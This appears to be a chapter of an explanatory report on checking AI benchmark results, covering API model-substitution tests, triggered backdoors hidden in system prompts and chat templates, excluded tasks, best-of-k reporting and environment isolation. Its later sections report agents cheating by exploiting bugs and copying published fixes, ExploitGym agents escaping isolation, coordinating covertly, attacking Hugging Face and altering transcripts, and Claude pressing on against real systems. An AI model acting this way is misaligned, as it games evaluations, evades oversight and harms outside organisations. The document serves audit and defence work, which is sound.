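> H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

P_actual(y | x) is the probability that the API returns the text y in reply to the prompt x, and P_spec(y | x) is the same probability for the stated model. The auditor reduces the collected answers to a single number, the test statistic, and rejects H₀ if that number passes a threshold. Rejecting an honest provider is a false alarm, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly reject about five of every 100 honest providers. The test's power is the probability that it rejects a provider who is substituting,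 so a test that never rejects anyone has no false alarms but also no power.

The obvious methods perform badly. Cai and colleagues asked models hundreds of times who they were, and got at best a family name and a developer. The models answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make other companies' models claim to be Meta's Llama. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version, but accuracy stayed near 50%, the same as guessing. An existing statistical test, which compares the two sets of answers position by position, did little better on quantised versions of smaller models. Its power was usually close to 0.05, the level expected by chance from a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

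### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that an honest provider's answer should be neither more nor less typical than the trusted copy's own answers. The procedure has five steps.

1. The auditor picks n ordinary prompts and sends each one to the API once.
2. The trusted copy answers each prompt m times with the same sampling settings.
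3. The auditor scores every answer by its average log-rank. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens by probability. If an answer's tokens had ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2, its score would be the average of log 1, log 1, log 3 and log 2, or about 0.45. Less predictable text scores higher.
4. For each prompt i, the auditor finds where the API's score falls among the m scores from the trusted copy: rᵢ = (number of lower scores + Uᵢ × number of equal scores) / m. Uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. With 100 local answers, of which 62 score lower and four tie, and with Uᵢ = 0.5, rᵢ is 0.64.
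5. The auditor checks whether the n values of rᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If H₀ is true, the API's answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. A substitute's answers often look less predictable to the trusted copy, which pushes the values towards 1. To measure the unevenness, Zhu and colleagues sort the values from smallest, r₍₁₎, to largest, r₍ₙ₎, and compute the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

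> ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

With four prompts, perfectly evenly spaced values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Observed values of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give ω² ≈ 0.02, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give ω² ≈ 0.61. An honest provider's ω² would exceed about 0.46 at most roughly one time in twenty, so the auditor would reject H₀ in the second case. A real audit needs far more than four prompts, because a substitute that handles only a few requests changes only a few of the values.

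Zhu and colleagues tested the method against quantised models, hidden system prompts, further training and completely different models. With the same number of API requests, it had more power than the older tests they compared it with.

### Allowing for honest differences between providers

The null hypothesis in that test holds only if the provider uses the auditor's exact settings. An honest provider that discourages repetition or adds a standard system prompt changes the distribution of answers, so it may fail the test. Mei and colleagues therefore test a composite null hypothesis, under which the provider is honest if its answers fit the stated model in any of a list of legitimate configurations.

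Their method, API-TAIL, begins with a score for how surprising an answer is. A token's surprisal is −log of the probability that the trusted copy gave it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For an answer of L tokens, with the trusted copy at temperature T:

> z(T) = Σₜ ( sₜ(T) − Hₜ(T) ) / √( Σₜ σₜ²(T) ), summed over tokens t = 1 to L

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that point under the trusted copy. An answer with 24 units more surprisal than expected and a total variance of 36 has z = 24/6 = 4, which is four standard deviations above the mean.

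The auditor then finds the temperature between 0.30 and 1.80 at which the batch's z scores sum as close to zero as possible. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, and this adjustment removes most of that shift. If a substitute writes a tenth of the answers, some individual answers still look strange at any temperature. Finally, the auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold by simulating honest audits under each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finding the count that only 5% of audits exceed in each configuration, and taking the largest of these counts. For batches of 200 answers, the thresholds were between five and eight.

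Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest services for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The main collection had 143,955 responses, including answers from the services for six substitute models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every honest service, within their 10% limit. They then simulated dishonest providers by mixing a substitute's answers with genuine ones. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, API-TAIL had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request format, with a median of 0.99. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

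The closest substitutes were much harder to detect. For Qwen3.8-27B, the main one was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. With short answers and 10% substitution, the test's power to detect it was 0.33 with 200 requests and 0.62 with 400. With long answers, the power was 0.69 when an outside company served the old release, but at most 0.07 when the developer's own platform did, even at 25% substitution and 400 requests. Services using 4-bit weights also passed the short-answer test almost every time. A provider that serves the previous release, or heavily compresses the current one, might well go undetected.

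In the short-answer comparison, the rank-based test had no power to detect 10% substitution by the main substitutes. Mei and colleagues, who proposed the rival test API-TAIL, ran this comparison and raised the rank-based test's threshold to tolerate the whole list of configurations, which Zhu and colleagues did not design it to do. The result still illustrates how being fair to honest providers can make substitution harder to detect. The list also affects API-TAIL. When Mei and colleagues shortened it by removing the settings that discourage repetition, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 26.9%.

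Both methods need the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply them to GPT-6 Astra or any other model whose developer keeps the weights private. Such models occupy many of the top places on leaderboards.

### Providers that recognise the test

Cai and colleagues describe an evasion that needs no statistics. The provider compares each incoming request with a list of known benchmark and identity questions, then sends matches to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. A test built on fixed or unusual prompts then passes no matter how little of the ordinary traffic the genuine model handles. Tests that send the same prompt many times are also vulnerable, because the provider can recognize the repetition. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts and send each one only once, so that an audit looks like normal use.

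An identity test on ordinary prompts protects customers better than it protects a recorded result. A provider can serve the stated model to the public but send recognised benchmark questions to a stronger one. The test would correctly identify the model answering ordinary prompts, but the benchmark score would come from the stronger model.

Keeping the questions secret helps here, since a provider cannot match text it has never seen. The provider might still recognize a test from a sudden burst of similarly formatted questions from a known evaluator. Testers can also examine the benchmark answers themselves. API-TAIL needs only one answer per prompt, so in principle an auditor could apply it to a saved transcript after calibrating it on similar questions. Recomputing the recorded outputs from known weights is a stricter check.

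### An altered system that passes every test question

The system behind an API includes more than a model. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (October 2026), Su, Xiang and colleagues divide it into six components: the model, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the documents it can retrieve, the supporting software, and any program that edits its answers. They altered one component at a time and checked whether a 120-task test detected the change. Nine runs covering three pairs of models produced 7,560 scored examples.

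One experiment added a malicious instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. On the ordinary test tasks, none of which contained the trigger, the altered version of Qwen2.5-7B always made the same decision as the clean one. On 58 other prompts that contained the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful, compared with 48% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. The rates may differ because more capable models follow hidden instructions more reliably.

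Better graders did not solve the problem. Averaged over six simpler alterations, a rule-based scorer accepted 88.6% of the altered systems' outputs, and GPT-5-nano, as a judge, accepted 94.1%. Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators miss more, but a couple of judging models seem too few to support that claim. GPT-5-nano was also more lenient with the clean system, accepting 99.7% of its outputs, compared with 97.6% for the rule-based scorer. When asked to look for signs of tampering, GPT-5-nano flagged 54.0% of clean outputs and 52.6% of outputs from the system with an altered prompt, so it could not distinguish the two.

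A mathematical limit gives reason to expect this. Let ε be the average difference between the clean and altered systems' output distributions on the test questions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Su and colleagues prove that, after N independent samples, an output-based test's probability of flagging the altered system is at most Nε higher than its probability of flagging the clean one. If ε is 0.0001, 200 samples give a difference of at most two percentage points. If ε is zero, no output-based test can tell the systems apart, however many samples it uses. The same limit applies to identity tests such as API-TAIL, because they also use only outputs.

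In such a case, the recorded score is the one the clean system would have earned, so it is still correct for a reader who wants only the percentage of tasks solved. But the record is false about C, because the run used a different system prompt from the one listed, and anyone who treats the score as evidence that the deployed system is safe could be badly wrong. Checks based on outputs can support the claim that the system behaved like M on the questions asked, but they can't show that nothing besides M and the stated prompt was running.

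Su and colleagues suggest comparing a digest of each component with the digest in a declared list, called a manifest. This caught all six simpler alterations and the trigger instruction without any test questions. It also flagged a harmless rewording of the system prompt, so a person still has to investigate each mismatch. The check covers only what the manifest lists. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, a third of the outputs changed but every digest still matched, because the manifest did not list sampling settings. It also omitted the chat template, the code that arranges messages before they reach the model. When they hid the malicious instruction there, every digest and every ordinary test answer still matched, but 86.2% of the altered system's outputs on the triggered prompts were harmful.

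Even a complete manifest is only as reliable as whoever computes its digests. If the provider reports them, a dishonest provider can return the expected values. Only proof from the hardware itself would make the check independent of the provider's word.

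## Which scenarios and attempts were counted?

Even when the right model runs with the right settings, its score depends on which tasks and attempts are counted. The formula represents these choices as S, the scenario set, and A, the aggregation. Either can differ from its description even if no one alters a transcript or any task's score.

### Tasks that drop out of the denominator

Suppose M solves 350 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but 23 tasks never ran because their containers wouldn't start. The log then holds 477 scores, and a script that averages them will report 350/477, or 73.4%. Dividing by all 500 tasks gives 70.0%.

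M's score on the whole benchmark could have been anywhere from 70.0%, if it had failed all 23 missing tasks, to 74.6% (373/500), if it had solved them all. Reporting 73.4% as a score for all 500 tasks amounts to assuming that M would have solved about 17 of the 23, the same rate as on the rest. In general, when m of N tasks are missing, the range of possible scores is m/N wide, here 4.6 percentage points.

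OpenAI has published results with this gap. According to its *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the model scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, excluding 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions could not run on the company's infrastructure. The announcement lists all 23 and gives a score of 52.1% if they are counted as failures. OpenAI (2025) again used a fixed subset of 477 tasks for its o3 and o4-mini release. A footnote discloses the 23 exclusions but not their effect on the scores.

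Other testers have used other subsets. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch AI's runs cover 484 tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. The tasks Epoch AI leaves out typically have tests that need network access, or a project version that conflicts with the software it should run on.

These exclusions probably made little difference. Epoch AI calculates that its 16 missing tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points. When it removed them from a published result for GPT-5 Mini, the score went from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI's scores also remain comparable with each other, though perhaps not with Anthropic's, because OpenAI uses the same subset for every model.

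Missing tasks are a much worse problem when the model caused them, because its score then rises as more of its failures end in crashes. For example, a weaker model might solve 300 tasks, fail 100, and crash the container on the remaining 100 by using too much memory. If the crashed tasks are excluded, it scores 300/400, or 75%, and overtakes M's 70.0%.

OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). But any benchmark that needs hundreds of working environments can lose some of them. One honest way to use fewer tasks is to give the smaller set its own name. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, for example, is a random subset of 50 tasks with its own leaderboard, so readers are unlikely to mistake its scores for results on all 500.

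### Interrupted and resumed runs

Because a long run that stops halfway is expensive to repeat, testers often resume it and run only the unfinished tasks. This is fair if a server outage cut those tasks off before M could complete them, but less fair if the harness also counts tasks that timed out as unfinished.

If 40 of M's 150 failures are timeouts and M has a 25% chance of solving each on a second try, rerunning them adds ten solved tasks on average and raises the score from 70.0% to 72.0%. The rerun can't lower the score because it excludes the tasks M already solved. If the new entries overwrite the old ones, the log still appears to show one attempt per task.

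If the new entries don't overwrite the old ones, some tasks appear twice. A script that counts entries instead of tasks will then give those tasks double weight, which may raise or lower the score.

### New questions under an old name

Benchmark makers find mistakes in their questions after publication. Leaving the mistakes in would make later scores less accurate, but correcting them creates a different test with the same name.

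FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark with hidden questions, is a large recent example. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that on 12 June 2026 the organisation corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 errors had caused the scorer to reject right answers, a model that solved every original Tier 4 problem would have scored 31/50, or 62%. The true effect depends on the individual errors, some of which may not have affected the answer.

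A rise from a version 1 score to a version 2 score therefore combines the model's progress with the effect of the corrections. Epoch AI labels the new version, counts the changes in a changelog and keeps the old version available, so a careful reader can separate the two effects. If a procurement document gives only the name "FrontierMath", its readers can't do this because they don't know which version was used.

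The cleanest remedy is to rerun the older models. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models after a major upgrade to its SWE-bench Verified set-up in February 2026 raised scores significantly. It also limited its default chart to results from the new version onwards. Rerunning models costs money, and it is impossible when providers have withdrawn them.

### Reporting the best of several runs

A model's outputs vary, so a developer can repeat a run and publish the highest score. To see how much this helps, suppose M always solves 300 of 500 tasks, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 100 half the time, independently. M solves 350 tasks on average. The standard deviation between runs (the typical distance from that average) is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, or one percentage point.

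If the scores of k equivalent runs roughly follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of them will on average be:

> μ + cₖσ, where cₖ = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz

Here z is a run's distance from the mean in standard deviations, φ(z) is the normal density at that point, and Φ(z) is the chance that another run falls below it. The factor k appears because any of the k runs could be the best, and the power k − 1 because all the others have to be lower. Calculating the integral gives:

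| Runs | Average gain from reporting the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

The best of five runs would thus solve about 356 tasks, for a score of 71.2%. This gain of 1.2 points is small, but the gap between two models on a leaderboard may be smaller. The gain is also fairly dependable, since at least one of five runs scores more than one standard deviation above the mean 58% of the time, compared with about 16% for a single run.

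The same five runs would average about 70.0%, but would score 79.4% under pass@5 (a task counts if any run succeeds) and 60.6% under pass^5 (a task counts only if all five succeed). Any of these rules is legitimate if the publisher states which one it used. OpenAI states that its tau-bench scores for o3 and o4-mini are averages over five runs. Averaging five runs of M would cut the standard deviation of the score from one point to about 0.45.

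Outsiders rarely learn how often developers publish only their best run, because the discarded runs leave no public trace. There is better evidence that repeated runs vary enough for the choice of run to matter. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tests on many models once a day from 17 to 31 August 2026. Scores changed enough from day to day to alter the ranking, and the top three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5) frequently swapped places. A company that could choose which day's results to publish might therefore have presented a more flattering ranking. Some of the variation may come from updates to the models, which daily scores alone cannot distinguish from chance.

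Sometimes nobody outside the developer knows what was counted in a score. In 2025, Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI wrote in a forum comment that Epoch's own test of OpenAI's o3-mini had produced 11% on FrontierMath. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses a 32% score that users could not reproduce with the public version. Glazer did not know what had produced the higher scores, and suggested some combination of extra computing power, tools, a different scaffold and majority voting over many answers. Majority voting would change A and the others would change C, but readers cannot tell from the published percentage which of them were used.

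### When the calculation changes

Most readers can check by hand how scores were combined into a simple percentage, but checking is much harder when a statistical model produces the published figure from the scores. This is the case for the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need.

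As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes, each model typically makes eight attempts at each of about 230 tasks, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for the probability of success:

> p = σ( β ( log h − log t ) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

In this formula σ is a function, not a standard deviation. The length of the task is t, the time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5. The software looks for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in the same family, so that a large group of similar tasks doesn't dominate.

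Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also subtracted a penalty based on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks of moderate length, and from there a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated the model's time horizon. METR calls the penalty a mistake. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although the transcripts and individual scores stayed the same. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can repeat this sort of calculation.

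Better results can also lower the horizon estimated from the fitted curve, though they could never lower a success percentage. When METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. With no failures on these short tasks to account for, the software could fit a much steeper curve, which dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

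Changing S has a large effect too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and found the long-term trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, about 15% of the total, most models' 50% horizons moved by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few machine-learning research tasks caused most of the drop. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

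How METR (2026) counted individual attempts mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from five to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then had no results left.

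METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. Two people who quote different figures without the counting rule could differ by a factor of more than 20, even though they are describing the same attempts.

### Listing the tasks and fixing a rule for errors

A manifest can cover the scenario set as well as the components of a system, with one line for each task that gives its identifier and a digest of its text, files and tests. The tester publishes a digest of the whole manifest with the result, and a reader can compare the manifest with the log to find missing, extra or duplicated tasks. Each task needs its own digest because a corrected question may keep its old identifier.

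A record of an evaluation needs to identify the tasks counted, as well as their number. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared how speech models represent vowels internally. Choosing different vowel categories, while keeping their number fixed, changed the gap between two kinds of representation by 0.146 on average, although the gap being measured was only 0.0545. Changing the number of categories had no measurable effect. These effect sizes may not carry over to benchmarks, but readers similarly learn little from "477 tasks" unless they know which tasks were included.

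A manifest cannot show that any task ran, since a dishonest tester can write a log entry for every identifier. It also cannot stop the tester from picking 477 easy tasks before creating the manifest.

The tester also needs a rule for errors, written before seeing any scores. For the 500-task run, it might be:

- If a server or container fails before M has received the task, run the task again, up to three times.
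- If M reaches a limit on time, tokens or cost, score whatever it has submitted, or give it 0 if it has submitted nothing.
- If M's own commands crash the container, give it 0.
- If a task still can't run after three retries, keep it in the denominator and publish the range of possible scores.

Epoch AI already sets parts of such a rule in advance. It says that on FrontierMath, a model that submits no answer gets 0, and a model that has used 660,000 of its million tokens must submit an answer in its next message. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that exceeds its token limit must submit the code as it stands.

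Counting every error as a failure is simpler and would stop anyone from gaining by a crash, but it blames the model for other people's faults. Epoch AI, for example, marked questions wrong in its GPQA-Diamond comparison after providers had repeatedly refused its requests. If reruns are allowed, the company serving M could return a server error whenever an attempt was going badly and so obtain a fresh one. Permitting reruns only before M receives the task would prevent this, but some genuine outages would then count against M. Whichever rule the tester adopts, publishing the number of reruns for each task would help readers notice abuse.

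### Registering runs before they start

None of these measures reveals that a published run was the best of five. To make that visible, the tester would have to register every run with an outside party before it starts, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Each entry would give the model, the configuration, the manifest's digest, the number of attempts and the version of the aggregation code. Afterwards, the tester would add the result, or an explanation if the run never finished. A reader who finds five entries and one published score could then ask about the other four. Runs that the tester cancelled after a bad start would also remain in the register.

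FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026, shows why it helps to separate official runs from other solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave each model the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 problems solved since August, with or without AI, and marks which solutions came from official runs, where a model gets one attempt per problem. Without those marks, a reader could mistake the results of many attempts for the score of a single run.

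Registration does not stop anyone from running a test privately. If the private runs are only rehearsals for a fresh registered run, their luck doesn't carry over, and M's expected score is still 70.0%. If the developer used them to find a better prompt, the higher score is genuine for that prompt. The more serious evasion is to finish five runs in private, register a supposedly new one, and submit the saved transcripts of the best. The registry would show an entry followed by a plausible log. Detecting this would require evidence of when the run took place, or an outside party to conduct the run.

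Cost discourages some private runs. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that their full benchmark costs less than $50 to run, so almost anyone could afford to repeat it five times. They also cite a figure of $26,000 for testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The cost of five such runs would deter a university group, but probably not a company that trains frontier models and can test them on its own computers.

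### Committing to a plan

A tester may want to commit to a plan without revealing it, for example because it describes secret questions. As with a hidden question file, the tester can publish a digest of the plan before the run and release the plan afterwards. The plan should include the task list, error rule, number of attempts and aggregation code, plus a long random string. Without the random string, an outsider could guess likely plans and compare their digests with the published one.

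This prevents the tester from secretly rewriting that plan, but the tester could still publish digests of ten different plans and later open only the one that gives the highest score. Numbering all commitments in one public register and requiring testers to open every one would expose this, unless the tester registers under other names.

A vague plan, such as "We will exclude invalid attempts", would still have allowed METR to choose any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on what "invalid" and "exclude" meant. Khaous and Wisniewski cite a brain-imaging project in which 70 teams received the same data and the same nine hypotheses, but each chose a different workflow, and their results differed. Including the analysis code in the plan, after testing it on invented scores, removes most of this freedom.

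But committed code may contain a mistake. If METR had committed to its software in February 2026, sticking to the plan would have preserved the penalty that inflated recent time horizons. The tester should be free to correct such an error, and can do so openly by publishing both the planned and corrected figures and the reason for the change.

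## Was the environment the one described?

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, disclosed that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. According to NIST, CAISI's testers learned this from transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation was unclear about which setting to use. They had left the connection on so that agents could install the software packages their tasks required. But anyone comparing the published scores would have assumed that E, the environment, was the same.

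Testers usually describe E in a settings file before a run, so the file records what they intended. The environment the agent gets also depends on the cloud service, the package registry, the age of the container image and whatever earlier attempts left behind.

### Internet access

SWE-bench uses real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so an agent with internet access can look up the fixes. NIST attributes at least 0.1% of CAISI's attempts on SWE-bench Verified to successful cheating of this sort, and at least 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Scale AI, another evaluator, found a larger effect on other benchmarks. According to NIST, models performed about 15% worse when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of those benchmarks.

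Newer models look up answers far more often than older ones. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared scores in a standard harness with scores in a strict one, which removed each project's history and blocked all network traffic except downloads from approved package registries. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and develops its own model, Composer 2.5.

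| Model | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 by almost three points in the standard harness but trails it by more than four in the strict one. Which model looks better to a buyer therefore depends on a setting that many result tables omit. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model had the largest drop in the study.

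Jain closed off the web and the project history together, so the drop can't be attributed to losing web access alone. The web was probably the main source of copied fixes. An AI auditor that read 731 Opus 4.8 transcripts from SWE-bench Pro found that the agent copied a published fix from the web in 57% of them and from the project history in 9%.

The auditor also judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, which would be about 55% of all the tasks. But its score fell by only 14 points when Jain closed both routes, so it could apparently have solved most of these tasks without looking anything up. Some of the 14-point drop may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation.

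A score from a test without internet access is therefore not necessarily more accurate. If customers will use an agent with a web connection, an offline test may understate what it can do for them. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but in hacking exercises it lets agents install packages and visit a list of approved sites.

A run described as "offline" may also have been offline for only part of the time. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that blocking GitHub proved difficult because both the scorer and the software that set up the agent needed the site. A useful record would list separately which connections were open during setup, the agent's attempt and scoring.

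### Memory, processors and time

Anthropic found that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the difference to how Anthropic and the leaderboard enforced the same resource figures. A container system takes two memory settings, a guaranteed amount and a limit above which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed the figure temporarily.

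To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks with six resource allocations, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no limit. Raising the limit to three times the recommended figure cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points, but raised the score by almost four. Without a limit, the agent solved tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

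The score was six points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, which would be 30 tasks on a 500-task benchmark. Limits also favour some models over others. In one statistics task, some models first install a large set of standard packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts at each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It recommends scepticism about leads of less than three points until the testers have documented and matched their configurations. It has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because the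 API responds more slowly when it is busy, but hasn't measured this.

Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, it ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that do not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach.

Its version numbers now also show which old results remain usable. A change to the first number, for new tasks or different resources, means testers must run the models again. A change to the second means they only need to rescore saved attempts, and a change to the third means they can keep the old scores. Pinning a package whose version used to change only changes the third number, which seems too lenient. If the package changed between two earlier runs, those runs used different environments, and pinning it afterwards does not make their scores comparable.

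### Images, packages and leftover files

A container starts from an image, a stored copy of its files and software. Testers often refer to an image by a name and a tag, such as "latest", but the publisher can later attach the same tag to a different image. *harbor-framework/harbor* (2026), one developer's automated security scan of the framework that runs Terminal-Bench 4.0, counted 20 uses of "latest" among the 84 benchmark packages bundled with it. Two runs with identical settings files could therefore have used different software, though the scan doesn't show that any score changed as a result.

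Keeping an old image can mean missing later corrections. The maintainers of SWE-bench had updated their images to remove the part of each project's history that contains the fix, but Jain was still using the older images. An image can also be too new for its task. In a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, the image dated from after the fix, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began looking for the published solution.

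Even a package's version number may not identify its contents. In July 2026, the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry of Python software, began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's Seth Larson, quoted by Willison, says the rule is meant to stop attackers with stolen credentials from poisoning old releases, and that he knows of no case of this happening. Inspect's logs list version numbers, which are enough to detect most accidental changes but not a malicious file added to an old release.

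Leftover state, such as a file that one attempt leaves in a shared cache, is harder to see in a log. The formula treats run(M, C, E, s) as a separate event for each scenario, which is wrong when attempts can affect each other. OpenAI disclosed an extreme case in July 2026.

### Evaluations whose isolation failed

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a software vulnerability to retrieve hidden text. According to OpenAI (2026), the environment did not provide direct internet access. The agents nevertheless reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the isolation beforehand.

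The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but their containers shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

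This undermines any score from those runs as evidence of what one agent can do alone. The investigators say that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached separately. A log that described each attempt as isolated would have been false, even if it named the right model and task. Agents had also made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the volume of material forced the investigators to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", and because their data did not include all the relevant activity.

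In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access, both evidence that the isolation wasn't working. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this evidence was, and the evaluations resumed.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Claude's prompt said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company providing the environment, had left the connection open. Neither company noticed until the review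 in July, although the earliest incidents dated from April. These six include only runs that ended in a break-in, so the number with an undocumented connection may be much larger.

In Anthropic's case, the configuration C included a false statement about E, which makes the model's behaviour harder to interpret. Claude had been told that nothing outside the exercise was reachable and, as one might expect, initially treated real systems as part of it. In its first report, Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as both. Anthropic suspected that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and said that the models had been willing to cause harm to complete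 a narrow task.

The first report gives some support for the later view. In all four runs of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. This is weak evidence about how the models differ, because there were so few runs and all of them used a misleading prompt. Anthropic has since added a pre-release test in which a hacking exercise is deliberately misconfigured and has no permitted solution.

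A simple connection test before the run would probably have exposed Anthropic's problem. OpenAI had tested its isolation and still missed the weakness, so it also needed someone watching the runs and better separation between containers.

### Why attackers might target a harness

A harness often holds the API keys used to make paid requests to the tested model and any judging model. It may also have access to cloud accounts, stored logs and unreleased models. Malicious code that took control of the harness might therefore steal the keys, change the environment and rewrite the scores.

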